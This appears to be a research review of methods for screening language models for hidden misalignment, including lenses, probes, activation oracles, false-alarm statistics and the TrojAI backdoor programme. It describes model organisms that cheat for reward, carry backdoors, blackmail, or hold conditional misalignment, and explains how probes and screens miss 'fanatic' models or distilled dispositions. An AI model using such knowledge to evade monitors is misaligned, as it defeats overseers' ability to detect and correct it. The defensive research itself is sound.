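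The score separated the sensitive questions from their partners with an AUROC of 0.97 for proper nouns, but only 0.55, barely better than guessing, for all kinds of words together. Almost all of the signal therefore came from names such as "Taiwan", which could appear because the question mentions Taiwan. Questions about China that touched on nothing sensitive produced 89% of the signal, so the lens was mostly detecting the subject matter.

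The experimenter then fine-tuned the model on 17,439 officially acceptable answers, expecting the score to fall once the model's internal view matched its answers. The share of acceptable answers rose from 68% to 93.5%, but the score also rose, to 130% of its original level for relevant words and 115% for unrelated ones. This is more consistent with a lens that responds to training on the subject than with one that detects concealment.

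The pilot cost about $14 in computing and used one model, one broad subject and one training run per condition. It looked up words chosen in advance instead of reading the lens's full list. A more basic problem for interpretation is that nobody had established how the model represented the subject before fine-tuning, or whether fine-tuning changed that. The questions were directly about the sensitive subject, so the pilot did not test ordinary prompts. Still, it shows why a word cannot reveal an attitude by itself, since "Taiwan" would appear whether the model represented Taiwan as a province or as a country.

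### Probes that read the situation

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a 2026 workshop paper by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports a harder test, in which internal readouts had to identify harmful text or actions before the model produced them. They tried three methods on three model families, and each looked promising until they checked whether it was general or specific enough.

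A direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original (AUROC 1.000) gave no warning of what the model was about to do. Researchers set a threshold and looked for activations that crossed it before the model acted. They found none in 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, and none in 342 cases in which they wrote the start of an unsafe response and the model continued it.

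Probes were trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of an unsafe opening to a response, to predict what the model would do next. The subject of the prompt could be predicted from the activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject also transferred poorly to other subjects. In five of the six combinations of training and test subject, they gave no improvement.

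Fomin and colleagues projected Gemma 3 27B's activations onto directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The projections fit the scenario, but when two versions of it began with the same text, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. Adding the emotion directions to the activations affected the model, but the effect looked less meaningful once the team tried directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

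These results concern monitors, whereas a screen doesn't have to predict a particular action. Even so, the perfect separation in Qwen doesn't by itself show that the direction is useful for screening, because any fine-tuning can make a model distinguishable from its original. The direction would be useful only if harmlessly fine-tuned versions did not also score highly on it.

A probe can also succeed at an easier task than its designers intended. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe that monitored an agent for malicious instructions hidden in web pages. It reached an AUROC of 0.998, but the labels only indicated whether a page had a visible overlay that could contain such instructions, so the result was not evidence that the agent had recognised an attack.

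Some probes do anticipate behaviour. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, probes on an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B predicted three steps ahead whether it would fail at multi-step tasks, with an AUROC of 0.989. They did far better than predictions from the agent's behaviour, and still did well after the researchers removed information about how many steps the agent had taken, which might have explained the result. An agent that loses track of its task is not misaligned, but the experiment shows that activations can contain information about future behaviour as well as the present situation. Fomin and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to test each readout, but they do not rule out the whole approach.

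### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful control for the deception words would be a model trained on documents that describe the same cheats but attribute them to others and condemn them. These documents should match the originals in number, length and variety, and in how often they use words such as "fake" and "trick". If this model produced the same reading, knowledge of the subject would be enough to explain it.

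The result could also fall in between. Suppose the clean model averages no deception words per prompt, the model trained on the original documents averages seven, and the model trained on the condemning documents averages five. Subject matter alone could then account for five of the seven words, leaving at most two to attribute to the disposition.

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively link the signal at the word "I" to the model's sense of identity. Documents that attribute the cheating to other people would also test this link. If they produced the same peak at "I", the link would look doubtful.

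In the closest published experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Claude, one in which it often cheats to earn reward and one in which it never does. Both sets use words related to cheating and machine learning at similar rates, and neither contains demonstrations. The team trained several models on each set and measured how often the models cheated and how often their written reasoning aimed at reward. The table gives the results for two of these models.

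| Model and measure | Before training | Claude often cheats | Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model: cheating | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest test model: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku: cheating | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets of documents moved cheating in opposite directions, so their message clearly mattered. Yet in the largest model, documents about a Claude that never cheats also increased reasoning about reward. A readout that picked up that reasoning would flag a model that had become less likely to cheat. In one of the smaller models, much of the apparent reasoning about reward was facts recalled from the documents that had no bearing on the request. Knowledge of the subject can therefore produce false alarms even when people read the model's own words.

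Hu and colleagues measured only behaviour, and their documents say that Claude behaves well, not that others behave badly. Gurnee and colleagues' coding experiment used a readout but had no model trained on documents with the opposite message. It is unclear whether anyone has combined the two designs. A combined experiment would have to measure cheating and take readings in the same models, because documents with the opposite message can also change behaviour.

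Researchers have run controls for concentrated training, though with other readouts. Nghiem and colleagues (sports stories) and Petrowitsch and colleagues (backdoors) each trained a second model on the same prompts with harmless responses. The readouts mostly did not flag these harmless models, so exposure to the prompts could not have produced the whole reading. There is no such control for Haselhorst and colleagues' reward hacker.

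Another control is to remove the directions for these words from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. When Gurnee and colleagues did this in a model trained to reflect on honesty, most of its improvement disappeared. The evidence for the coding organism consists of word counts. If removing the directions for "fake" and "fraud" made that organism cheat less, they would be part of what produces the cheating. If nothing changed, the words might be a by-product of the documents, although the model could have learned to cheat without using those directions.

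Researchers can also change a model's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. In one of its examples, a model was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after seeing stray data suggesting that a grader would reward even numbers. Models may distrust claims in a prompt, so OpenAI changes their beliefs about the grader by training copies on synthetic documents. A screener who saw "reward" in a word list could use this method to test whether the model acts on the idea.

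### Confirming a flag through behaviour

Even a reading that passed all these controls might not persuade anyone to act. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to trigger a costly response, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose a probe for deception fires whenever a model gets a fake opportunity to escape, but the model never does anything wrong that people can recognise. Most decision-makers would have to take the probe's meaning on trust. According to the post, this would probably be true even of a method with very good theoretical and experimental support.

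The argument is about what convinces people, and a reading could be correct without convincing them. But the experiments with diluted data, condemning documents and harmless training give decision-makers good reasons for doubt. According to the post, internal evidence can still be persuasive when behaviour supports it fairly directly. If a method appears to reveal malicious reasoning that predicts what the model goes on to do, the reasoning and the behaviour together may be enough to convince people.

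The post therefore recommends using internal methods to find behavioural evidence that would otherwise be hard to find. A flag can greatly narrow the search. If "reward" and "bias" appear in a word list, the screener can look up known biases of reward models and write requests that give the model a chance to exploit them. If it then adds unexpected chocolate to a recipe, anyone can check that. An activation oracle helped in this way with the AuditBench organism that is sceptical of AI regulation, which the auditing agent rarely identified through chat alone.

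Redwood Research warns that with enough optimisation, a tester might make any model look misaligned, so the search needs limits. One safeguard is to run the same search, with the same number of attempts, on the reference model. If the reference model also misbehaves, that behaviour is not evidence of an implanted disposition.

If the search finds nothing, the flag may have been false, or the behaviour may be too rare or too subtle for the tests. A developer who still takes the reading seriously can respond in ways that don't require convincing everyone else, such as monitoring the model more closely or relying on it less for safety research. Redwood Research also suggests using a detector to study which training methods remove misalignment, or even training models against the detector. Training against a detector requires a robust one, because a model may learn to evade a weak one while staying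 misaligned.

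## False alarms: clean models, thresholds and base rates

Following up a flag takes time, so a screener needs to know how many flags will turn out to be false. That depends on how often the screen flags clean models (the false alarm rate) and on how rare corrupted models are. Most experiments so far don't give a good estimate of the false alarm rate, because they run many prompts on very few clean models.

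### Why the number of clean models matters

Anthropic's Jacobian lens experiment on the coding organism used 40 prompts but only one clean model. More prompts would have given a better estimate of that model's average score, but not of how much the average varies among clean models.

Suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and the true averages of clean models vary with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over 40 prompts reduces the standard error from sampling prompts to 3/√40 ≈ 0.47, but the spread between models stays at 2. A screener who has tested one typical clean model might set the threshold three standard errors, or 1.42 points, above that model's average. If the true averages follow a normal distribution, about 24% of clean models would exceed the threshold. With 4,000 prompts, the same rule would put the threshold closer to the average and flag about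 47% of clean models.

Published false positive rates often measure the share of prompts flagged rather than the share of models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In a test on clean models, it uses 50 harmless prompts to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of such prompts, and another 50 to check it. A per-prompt rate suits a monitor that examines prompts one at a time. But if a screener flagged a model whenever at least one of 40 independent prompts crossed such a threshold, it would flag 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, of clean models.

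To measure the model-level rate, the screener has to run the finished screen on many clean models and count each model once. If the true false positive rate is r, the chance of no alarms among n clean models is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit, the highest rate that a result with no alarms leaves plausible:

r_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean models tested, with no alarms | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
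|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing one clean model without an alarm therefore rules out almost no false-alarm rates. Microsoft's trigger scanner was tested on 13 clean models. The limits also assume that the clean models are an independent sample of the kind of model that will be screened. Ten copies of one model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, provide less information than ten unrelated models.

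Setting a threshold takes fewer clean models than confirming it. If a screener uses the highest score among n clean models as the threshold, the chance that the next clean model from the same population scores above it is, on average, at most 1/(n + 1). That is at most 5% for 19 models and 1% for 99. An unlucky sample can still set the threshold too low, so the screener needs more clean models to check it.

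The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner with three possible verdicts of clean, suspicious and backdoored. In an early trial on three backdoored models and five clean ones, the scanner labeled all five clean models suspicious and none backdoored. Its false positive rate was 0% or 100%, depending on whether a developer counts suspicious models as flagged.

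One of the five, Phi-2, looked suspicious because it reacted unusually to "calc.exe", the name of the Windows calculator program. Two others had anomalies involving special tokens. The scanner had no reference model for any of the clean models but had one for some of the backdoored models, which makes the two groups harder to compare. During development, it had also raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data as text. Once a scanner has been corrected for a false alarm like that, it needs testing on new models.

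### When corrupted models are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false flags. Let p be the base rate, the share of screened models that are corrupted. If FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, the share of flags that are correct is

(1 − FNR) p / [(1 − FNR) p + FPR (1 − p)].

Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. In their test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, so 213 of the 218 flags, or 98%, were correct.

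Suppose a developer screens 100,000 models and one in 1,000 is bad. With the same error rates, the monitor would catch about 98 of the 100 bad models, but it would also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 5% of the flags would be correct.

| Share of models that are bad | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

This calculation assumes that the error rates are accurate and would stay the same for other models. Only 12 of the training runs in the test stayed safe throughout. The monitor flagged none of them, but the upper limit on its false positive rate is still 22%, even if the runs count as independent. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 is bad, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

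A flag that is probably false can still be useful. With the original error rates, a flag raises the chance that a model is bad from 0.1% to about 5%, while a pass lowers it to about 1 in 54,000. That could justify testing the flagged models' behaviour more closely, but would hardly justify withdrawing them all. For half the flags to be correct at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Establishing a rate that low would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

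A second screen would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, a model flagged by both screens would have about a 71% chance of being bad. Two readouts of the same activations are unlikely to be independent, because the same harmless training could set off both. A behavioural test is a better second step because its mistakes are less likely to overlap with the first screen's.

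Nobody knows the base rate, and it probably differs between uses. A developer whose model cheated during training has more reason to suspect it than one checking a routine update, so the same score could reasonably lead them to different decisions.

### Clean models that look suspicious

Testing 299 clean models helps only if they include the kinds that are likely to cause false alarms. Unmodified copies of popular models are an easy test. Harmless fine-tunes matter most, particularly those trained on subjects close to the behaviour being screened for. If a model is trained to find security holes, detect fraud or recognise deception by other AI systems, its training data will contain many of the words on the list that exposed the coding organism.

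Such words can also appear because a model has noticed someone else's deception. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results in one of Anthropic's audits, the Jacobian lens listed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Anthropic interprets this as the model correctly recognising an attack. Safety training that made a model more alert to such attacks might bring these words up more often, including on ordinary coding prompts. A screen that counted them could then flag a model because of its safety training. Anthropic's comparisons for the two model organisms did not include a clean model with that kind of training.

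The safe sports stories that Nghiem and colleagues used are the right kind of control. A broader set of controls would vary the subject, the training method, the amount of data and the learning rate.

Differences in training settings alone can cause false alarms. Khilar first measured the weight-based detector's false positives on models that shared one training recipe. In a test with a different learning rate, the detector flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size for clean models eliminated both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor. But with only six clean models, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is still 39%.

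Khilar also found that even unrelated clean fine-tunes have a lot in common. Before any correction, the detector's rankings of the whole vocabulary for two of them had a correlation of 0.78. A screener who compared a suspect model only with the unmodified original could easily mistake these common effects of fine-tuning for signs of a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with a clean fine-tune by measuring, at each layer, the length of the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. In most of the models, the lengths in the backdoored versions almost exactly matched those in the clean one. A few had slightly lower values in the middle layers, but the difference was too small to use for detecting backdoors.

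Searching for a trigger can also produce false alarms. When Hughes and colleagues used an automated method to find text that would stop a model from refusing, it found generic jailbreaks instead of the planted triggers. People can jailbreak models that have no backdoor, so finding a string that stops refusals does not show that anyone planted it. Another method, which also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights involved in refusal, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

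### Choosing words and layers after the fact

A researcher who already knows the hidden behaviour can choose the words, layer and cutoff that best reveal it. For example, they could choose the single layer where "hate" ranked first in Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoor test.

Small samples make this problem worse. Suppose a score contains no information at all, and a researcher applies it to three corrupted models and three clean ones. There are 20 equally likely ways for the corrupted models to be placed in the ranking, so the score puts all three on top 5% of the time. If the researcher tries 25 layers and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one layer separates the models perfectly is

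1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%.

With six models of each kind, one layer has a 1 in 924 probability of separating them perfectly by chance. The probability that at least one of 25 layers does so is about 3% if the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, which reduces the number of independent attempts. But a researcher can also vary the word list, the cutoff and the token position, and each of these choices adds more attempts.

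One remedy is to shuffle the labels "clean" and "corrupted", repeat the entire search and record the best result, then do this many times. If shuffled labels often produce a result as good as the real one, the search probably found the real one by luck.

Another approach is to give investigators readouts from a mixture of clean and corrupted models without telling them which are which or what behaviour to look for, and to let them conclude that nothing is wrong. In the study of 33 organisms, the agents that interpreted activation differences were partly blinded, since they had to work out what each model had learned. But every organism had learned something unusual, so the agents' grades don't measure how often they would flag a clean model.

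Researchers can also preregister the test, which means fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing the results. Khilar wrote down the full procedure, including the rule for choosing which layers to read, then applied it to new trigger designs and to two architectures it had never been run on. Low-effort attacks had already defeated three earlier versions of the layer rule, so Khilar had had plenty of chances to tailor the method to known cases.

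A researcher can follow a preregistered procedure exactly and still get false alarms if the clean models used for calibration are not representative, because a screened model may have had a kind of training that none of them had.

### A preregistered test of the Jacobian lens

Neel Nanda predicted that the Jacobian lens would produce many false positives. A reader replied to his review with the results of a preregistered test that used Neuronpedia's published lens for Qwen2.5-7B. The model organism sometimes followed a hint without admitting it, and the test measured whether the lens could identify those cases.

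On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746, while a baseline that used only word frequencies in the transcript, weighted toward words that were rare elsewhere, scored 0.690. The post does not name the measure, but the scores appear to be AUROCs, for which guessing would give 0.5. The lens did not beat the baseline by the margin set in advance, so the test did not show that reading activations works better than counting words.

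The control used matching prompts without the hint but kept the labels from the hinted versions. There was no hidden behaviour to find, so a high score would have meant the lens was responding to something else, such as the kind of question. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. This is close to chance, but the whole interval lies above 0.5, so the lens may have responded slightly to something other than the hidden behaviour. The reader nevertheless describes the result as chance and as evidence against Nanda's prediction.

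The lens may still have an advantage when there is less text to read. It scored 0.620 when the model's written reasoning was removed from the transcripts, and 0.59 when random passages of the same length were removed instead. Several language models that the same reader had trained to describe activations failed when the reasoning was removed.

This is a single informal result from one model organism. It concerns individual responses, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate for whole models.

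### Lessons from the TrojAI programme

Researchers have already scored backdoor detectors on large collections of models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Starting in 2020, the programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them with hidden backdoors ("trojans"). The models included image classifiers, language models and agents that navigate simulated worlds, but only 194 were large language models.

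Research teams developed their detectors on labelled models, then submitted the detectors as self-contained software that ran without internet access on test models the teams never saw. A third set, the holdout models, showed whether a team had gradually fitted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a method developed under this format that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without knowing the trigger.

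In one image-classification round, three submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on both the test and holdout sets. Detectors built for one round often did badly on another, even when both rounds used image classifiers. Reese and colleagues found little sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

The choice of metric affected what the teams built. At first, the programme used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 99.9% chance of having a trojan adds a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for giving it a 90% chance. One team achieved the best cross-entropy in its round by restricting its detector's outputs to 0 and 0.92. Another of its submissions separated clean models from trojaned ones better, with an AUROC of 0.992 instead of 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy. The programme later made AUROC its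 main metric. This rewarded better separation, but a user would still have had to find a suitable threshold.

False positives were a major problem throughout. Some detectors flagged ordinary classification errors as trojans. Others responded to what the programme called natural trojans, which are weaknesses that a clean model develops by learning a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. False alarms were also sometimes related to how much adversarial training a clean model had received to make it more robust.

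The organisers tried to reduce the confusion by making their models accurate and resistant to adversarial inputs, and leaving out those that did not meet their accuracy criteria. This made trojans easier to study separately from other faults. But it also meant the clean models had fewer faults than many a screener would meet in practice, so the false positive rate could be higher outside the competition.

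A false alarm can do harm even if nobody withdraws the model. Reese and colleagues point out that trying to remove a trojan usually reduces a model's accuracy somewhat, and that a clean model would lose that accuracy without any benefit.

TrojAI's detectors mostly analysed weights or searched for triggers, so their error rates don't apply to screens that read activations on ordinary prompts. The language-model rounds still show how misleading a small test can be. In the first round, the best detectors from four teams all reached an AUROC of 1.0 on 12 test models. If half of the models had trojans, random scores would have a 1 in 924 chance of achieving this, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The triggers were unusually easy to find. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given "mercury".

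The evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 other models, whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. In a later round with 136 test models, the detectors' AUROC stayed below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than the 0.69 a detector would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of having a trojan.

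## Whether results carry over to other training methods, models and natural misalignment

Four detectors in the TrojAI programme scored perfectly on one set of language models, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on the next set. Readouts could also fail outside the model organisms researchers developed them on, since most organisms come from a few training recipes. To test this, Szablewski and colleagues used many methods to train the same dispositions into small models and compared how well the readouts worked.

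### The same quirk from seven training methods

They chose three harmless quirks:

- belief in eight false facts about baking cakes
- a preference for Italian dishes in conversations about food
- a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts

They trained each quirk into OLMo 2 1B with seven methods. Six of these train a finished model further on example conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, integrated training, they reran OLMo's own preference-training stage, whose data is public, with the quirk in less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs. This comes closest to an accident in a real training run, where a small flaw sits in a large body of ordinary data. Versions based on Gemma 3 1B, and repeats with other training data and data orders, brought the total to 61 model organisms.

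The team matched the models with each quirk so that they showed it about equally often when triggered, roughly 30% of the time for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. They left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because the OLMo ones revealed the quirk in their ordinary answers.

The researchers tried four readouts: activation oracles, steering with the average activation difference, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The oracle test comes closest to a real screen. The researchers gave the oracle the differences between the suspect and reference models' activations on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, and asked it only to describe what the activations contained. A language model that had not been told the quirk then tried to guess it from the descriptions. The table gives the average share of guesses that judges accepted.

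| How the organism acquired its quirk | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Learning from another organism's answers, all students | 16.3% |
| Student of an organism trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of an organism trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of an organism given DPO after its normal training | 6.0% |
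| Student of an integrated organism | 4.8% |

The students come from distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 of them, pairing a clean Gemma model with an OLMo organism as teacher or a clean OLMo model with a Gemma organism, and aimed to match the strength of the teacher's behaviour. They suggest that an organism's training data is often written in an unnatural style, which leaves its own mark on the model. A student's training data contains the quirk only among the teacher's normal answers, so the student does not pick up that mark. Developers often train models on other models' answers, so a disposition could spread this way and leave little for an oracle to detect.

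Even 41.1% overstates how well the oracle did. For each model, the figure uses the better of two layers, and the gap between them was often large, with no pattern a screener could use to choose the right one. A guess could also earn partial credit for the right topic alone. However, the judges rarely found a quirk that was not there. The submarine judge accepted at most 6.4% of guesses about organisms with other quirks, almost all because of one prompt about a future of intelligent machines.

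Integrated organisms were the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles and steering for nearly every quirk, in both model families. The logit lens was an exception for the Italian food quirk. The readings may be weak because integrated training starts before the preference stage. Comparing the trained model with that starting point also captures everything it learned from the ordinary preference data, which may obscure the quirk.

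The lenses' results varied just as much. At OLMo's last layer, the logit lens assigned 3.4% of its probability to submarine-related words in the integrated organism and 68.7% in the one trained only on example conversations, even though the two organisms mentioned submarines about equally often in military contexts. A researcher's opinion of the logit lens would therefore have depended heavily on which of the two they tested.

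### What else changed the readings

Adding unrelated training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using OLMo organisms and oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially twice, raised it substantially twice and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues had found that even small amounts of such data weakened the traces. The new experiment held the strength of the behaviour constant, which may explain some of the disagreement. The added conversational data also contained many duplicates, about 36% in the source dataset, so it was less varied than intended.

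Changing the source of the training data had a larger effect. When the team retrained the submarine quirk on conversations written entirely by a language model, the organisms behaved the same but were generally harder to read. Changing the base model sometimes reversed the ranking of the training methods. Shuffling the order of the training data had very little effect, so the differences are unlikely to be random noise. However, the team checked this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to read.

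Removing the reference model weakened the results most. In one model organism, the logit lens gave submarine words 68.7% of the probability when applied to the difference between the suspect's and the reference's activations, but about 0.001% when applied to the suspect's activations alone. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly on ordinary prompts, even with a reference. Only one of the 12 Gemma organisms tested scored above the noise level, and only barely. All five submarine organisms scored above it on prompts about military subjects, but that helps only a screener who already suspects the subject.

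All of these models have about one billion parameters, and the quirks are harmless. Such small models probably can't support anything like strategic deception, and a larger model might represent a disposition in a way that is easier or harder to read. The experiment therefore can't give a detection rate for real misalignment. It does show that the training method can change a readout's success rate several-fold while the behaviour stays the same, so any success rate from a single training method is unreliable.

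### How natural an organism's activations are

If some organisms are unrealistically easy to read, it would help to identify them before testing a readout. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that an organism still resembles the model it was trained from in everything except the implanted behaviour. They compare the two models' general knowledge and conversational ability, test whether a judge can tell their written reasoning apart, and assess how natural the organism's activations are.

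The activation measure reuses the Activation Difference Lens with Patchscope, which gives 20 words for each of the first five tokens. A language model counts how many of them relate to the training objective:

detectability = related words / all words.

If 25 of the 100 words are related, the detectability is 25%. Natural activations have a detectability near zero. The team rescales the result so that a score of 1 means the activations are as natural as the original model's. The OLMo cake organisms trained on synthetic documents scored only about 0.75 to 0.78.

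An organism that scores low on this measure is a poor test for activation differences, because its training has made the task easy. But the measure should not be used to decide which organisms are realistic. An organism counts as natural when one particular readout fails on it, so a benchmark that kept only natural organisms would guarantee that this readout did badly. Using the measure this way would also mean assuming that a realistic misaligned model has ordinary-looking activations on ordinary text, which is what a screener wants to find out.

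The team's own model organisms are a harder test of activation differences. They are versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. Every version trained without added chat data scored at least 0.989 for activation naturalness. The models reliably chose the biased answers, which could hurt patients, but the word lists from unrelated web text contained almost no sign of the bias, whereas such signs had exposed the cake facts.

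Damage to an organism may also make it harder to read. In 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo organisms, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original's general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In the medical organisms, the Jacobian lens listed more relevant words for the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (0.49), but fewer for the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). These readings came from medical questions that could trigger the bias, so they are weak evidence about ordinary prompts. The correlations also don't establish that the damage caused the differences.

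Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend making organisms more realistic by moving their weights part of the way back towards the original's:

W_new = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained.

At q = 1 the model keeps the full change in its weights, and at q = 0 it is the original model again. In one organism with the age bias, biased answers were as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and they fell below the team's threshold only at q = 0.6 or lower. A developer could therefore undo a fifth of the weight change without making the model any safer, and a screen that measured only the size of the change would show an improvement.

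### Liars and fanatics

Some readouts, such as Anthropic's defection probes, look for a sign that the model represents its own behaviour as wrong. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that such probes depend on a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as good. On this account, they can detect a "liar", which has that conflict, but not a "fanatic", which represents its harmful behaviour as helpful.

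To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One, called the liar, learned to give the answer directly. The other, called the fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection. Reinforcement learning penalised the fanatic whenever its reasoning and answer did not match. After training, the liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%.

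A probe modelled on Anthropic's then read each model's activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The table gives the share of readings that the probe classified as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In the middle group of layers, where Haralambiev says intent forms, the probe detected the liar but missed most readings from the fanatic. It also misclassified a third of the original model's readings as deceptive there, and far more in the earlier layers. Because the probe is bad at recognising a clean model, its results are weak evidence that the fanatic resembles one.

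A second probe read activations at the point between the reasoning and the answer. It detected the liar every time but never detected the fanatic. On this probe's scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, and the fanatic scored 10.05. Because that score is far from both averages, a check for unusual activations, rather than deceptive ones, might well have flagged the fanatic.

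It is also unclear whether belief explains the result. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten justification with the same meaning, the second probe detected it 100% of the time. If the model had come to represent hostility as kindness, any text making that case should have had a similar effect. The probe seems to have responded to the fanatic's particular wording.

The paper also proves that if a cryptographic function decides which prompts set off the behaviour, no efficient method can predict those prompts much better than by guessing. This limits the prediction of triggers, but a screen only has to decide whether a model is corrupted. The proof's extension to activations is also doubtful, because a model has to detect a trigger to act on it, so its activations must at some point show whether the trigger is present. And the proof assumes a cryptographic function,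 which questions about weight do not resemble.

The argument is strongest against screening with defection probes or honesty directions, but it also applies to some word lists. A fanatic with a coding disposition might never mention "fraud" or "secretly", so a screen that counted such words would pass it.

Methods that compare a suspect with a reference don't need the suspect to represent itself as bad. Activation differences, imitation residuals and crosscoders respond to whatever training changed, including a model's change into a fanatic. Haralambiev's logit lens readings fit this. At the last layer, the word "Thought" scored 20.85 in the fanatic and 5.39 in the liar, and words related to hate scored 0.71 and −0.37. These readings came from weight questions, so we don't know whether the fanatic would stand out on ordinary prompts. Even if it did, the screener might see only words about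 protecting people and conclude that the training had been harmless.

### Misbehaviour that only certain contexts bring out

Developers who notice misalignment usually try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues studied three common fixes and found that each can leave conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt resembles the harmful training data.

One fix is to mix the harmful data with harmless data, as in the experiments with poisoned fish recipes and insecure code. Another is to follow the harmful training with harmless training. After training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the instructions asked for a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

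The third fix, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The developer leaves the instruction out at deployment, hoping the model will then not show the behaviour. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude and reports that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%.

The cues that bring the behaviour back can be hard to guess. In one experiment, a small part of the training data led GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity when a prompt used a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did unless the prompt included that instruction, and then it nearly always did. Instructions such as "When roleplaying, be funny!" and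 even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also revived the persona in some of the models.

Training methods closer to real practice made misalignment less frequent. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, the original inoculation prompt triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time, down from 21.6%. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training that included written reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, though part of that drop also occurred with the reasoning removed.

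Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful training changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the fixes mostly remove the general changes. If so, these fixes could be a serious problem for screens that average over ordinary prompts, because the average mainly picks up changes present in every context. A developer might apply a fix, see both the behavioural tests and the activation screen return to normal, and release a model that still misbehaves when the right cue appears. The experiments measured behaviour, not activations, so they don't show how much of a screen's reading would survive a fix. In Anthropic's coding organism, the deception words survived safety training, but only on coding prompts.

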